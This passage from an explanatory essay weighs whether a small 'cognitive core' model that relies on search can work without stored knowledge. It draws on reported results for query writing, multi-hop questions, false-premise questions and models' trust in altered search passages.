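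One objection is that a model needs stored facts to determine what to look up. If a model hasn't learned that grapefruit interferes with some medicines, nothing would prompt it to search for this when a patient asks for breakfast ideas. Karpathy wants the core to detect when it lacks knowledge, but Ponkshe and colleagues didn't test this ability. They inserted the token that starts a search at the beginning of every answer, so the models never decided whether to search.

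The results do show that models can get better at writing queries. When a stronger model wrote the queries, the ordinary models improved more than the search-trained ones, which suggests that the search-trained models' own queries were already better. Questions that need several facts were much harder. After fine-tuning, the largest search-trained model got 74.4 per cent of TriviaQA questions right but only 14.1 per cent on MuSiQue, where a model needs the answer to one question to ask the next. It could search twice for each MuSiQue question, so the lack of a second search can't explain the low score.

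Goedecke doubts that reasoning can be separated from knowledge. People learn a technique from particular examples, and a model stripped of those examples might lose the technique too. He also cites Anthropic research suggesting that larger models form broader concepts, such as "animal" as well as "dog". If good reasoning depends on such concepts, a small model may not have room for enough of them.

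Even understanding a search result takes background knowledge. Readers can't tell when a ceasefire ended from "the ceasefire held until Ramadan" unless they know when Ramadan fell that year. A model could look that up, but each new result may contain more things to look up. Singh and colleagues' accuracy results fit this objection, since larger and better-trained models made better use of the passages. But those models may also have been better at reading in general, so the results don't isolate the effect of background knowledge.

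Karpathy accepts much of this. He told Patel that a model which looked everything up couldn't think in its head, and that the core should learn a basic curriculum but not esoteric facts. The core would have room for that curriculum, since a model with a billion parameters could hold about 40 million of Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies under ideal training. The more modest proposal, to keep common knowledge in the weights and leave rare facts to search, is therefore much more plausible than a reasoner without facts. Developers would still have to decide which facts count as common, and a model that assists doctors would need a different basic curriculum from one that assists programmers.

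### Errors with the facts in the prompt

A cognitive core would have to rely on the text it finds, but models also make mistakes about text in their prompts. DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in DEEPSEEK, and Nguyen and colleagues' models gave false answers to questions about passages that didn't contain the answer.

Answering questions about a supplied text is harder when the text is long. Cheng and colleagues tested their models on texts of up to 32,000 tokens. The model without the lookup table answered 34.5 per cent of the questions correctly, and the one with it 40.5 per cent. An earlier version of the model with the table scored 44.0 per cent, so the exact differences mean little, but all the models got more than half the questions wrong. They were base models, much smaller than the best current chatbots, so their scores don't indicate how often a chatbot would make such mistakes.

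A question can also contain a false assumption, and FreshQA includes such questions to test whether a model rejects the assumption or answers as if it were true. After fine-tuning, with search available, Ponkshe and colleagues' largest search-trained model handled only 3.2 per cent of them correctly, and the ordinary model 5.6 per cent. On questions with valid assumptions, they scored 32.7 and 30.3 per cent. A search for details of an event that never happened may return pages about a similar event, and a model that relies on its results for the answer can easily take a name or date from them.

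Search results can also be wrong. Ponkshe and colleagues altered passages to support false values, such as 1889 instead of 1879 for Albert Einstein's year of birth. Without a passage, the largest of their fine-tuned search-trained models gave the true value about 1.3 times the probability of the false one, averaged over 1,000 facts. With an accurate passage, this rose to 2.2 times. With an altered passage, the model gave the false value 2.5 times the probability of the true one, compared with only 1.8 times for the ordinary model.

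Developers usually want a model to follow the supplied text, especially when a fact has changed since pretraining. On HaluEval and RAGTruth, which test whether answers agree with a text, the search-trained models preferred the supported answer more often than the ordinary models did. In both tests the models chose between two written answers, which is easier than writing an accurate one. A model that follows its sources more closely will also repeat more of their errors, unless it has enough stored knowledge to detect mistakes such as the claim that Einstein published his theory of special relativity at 16.
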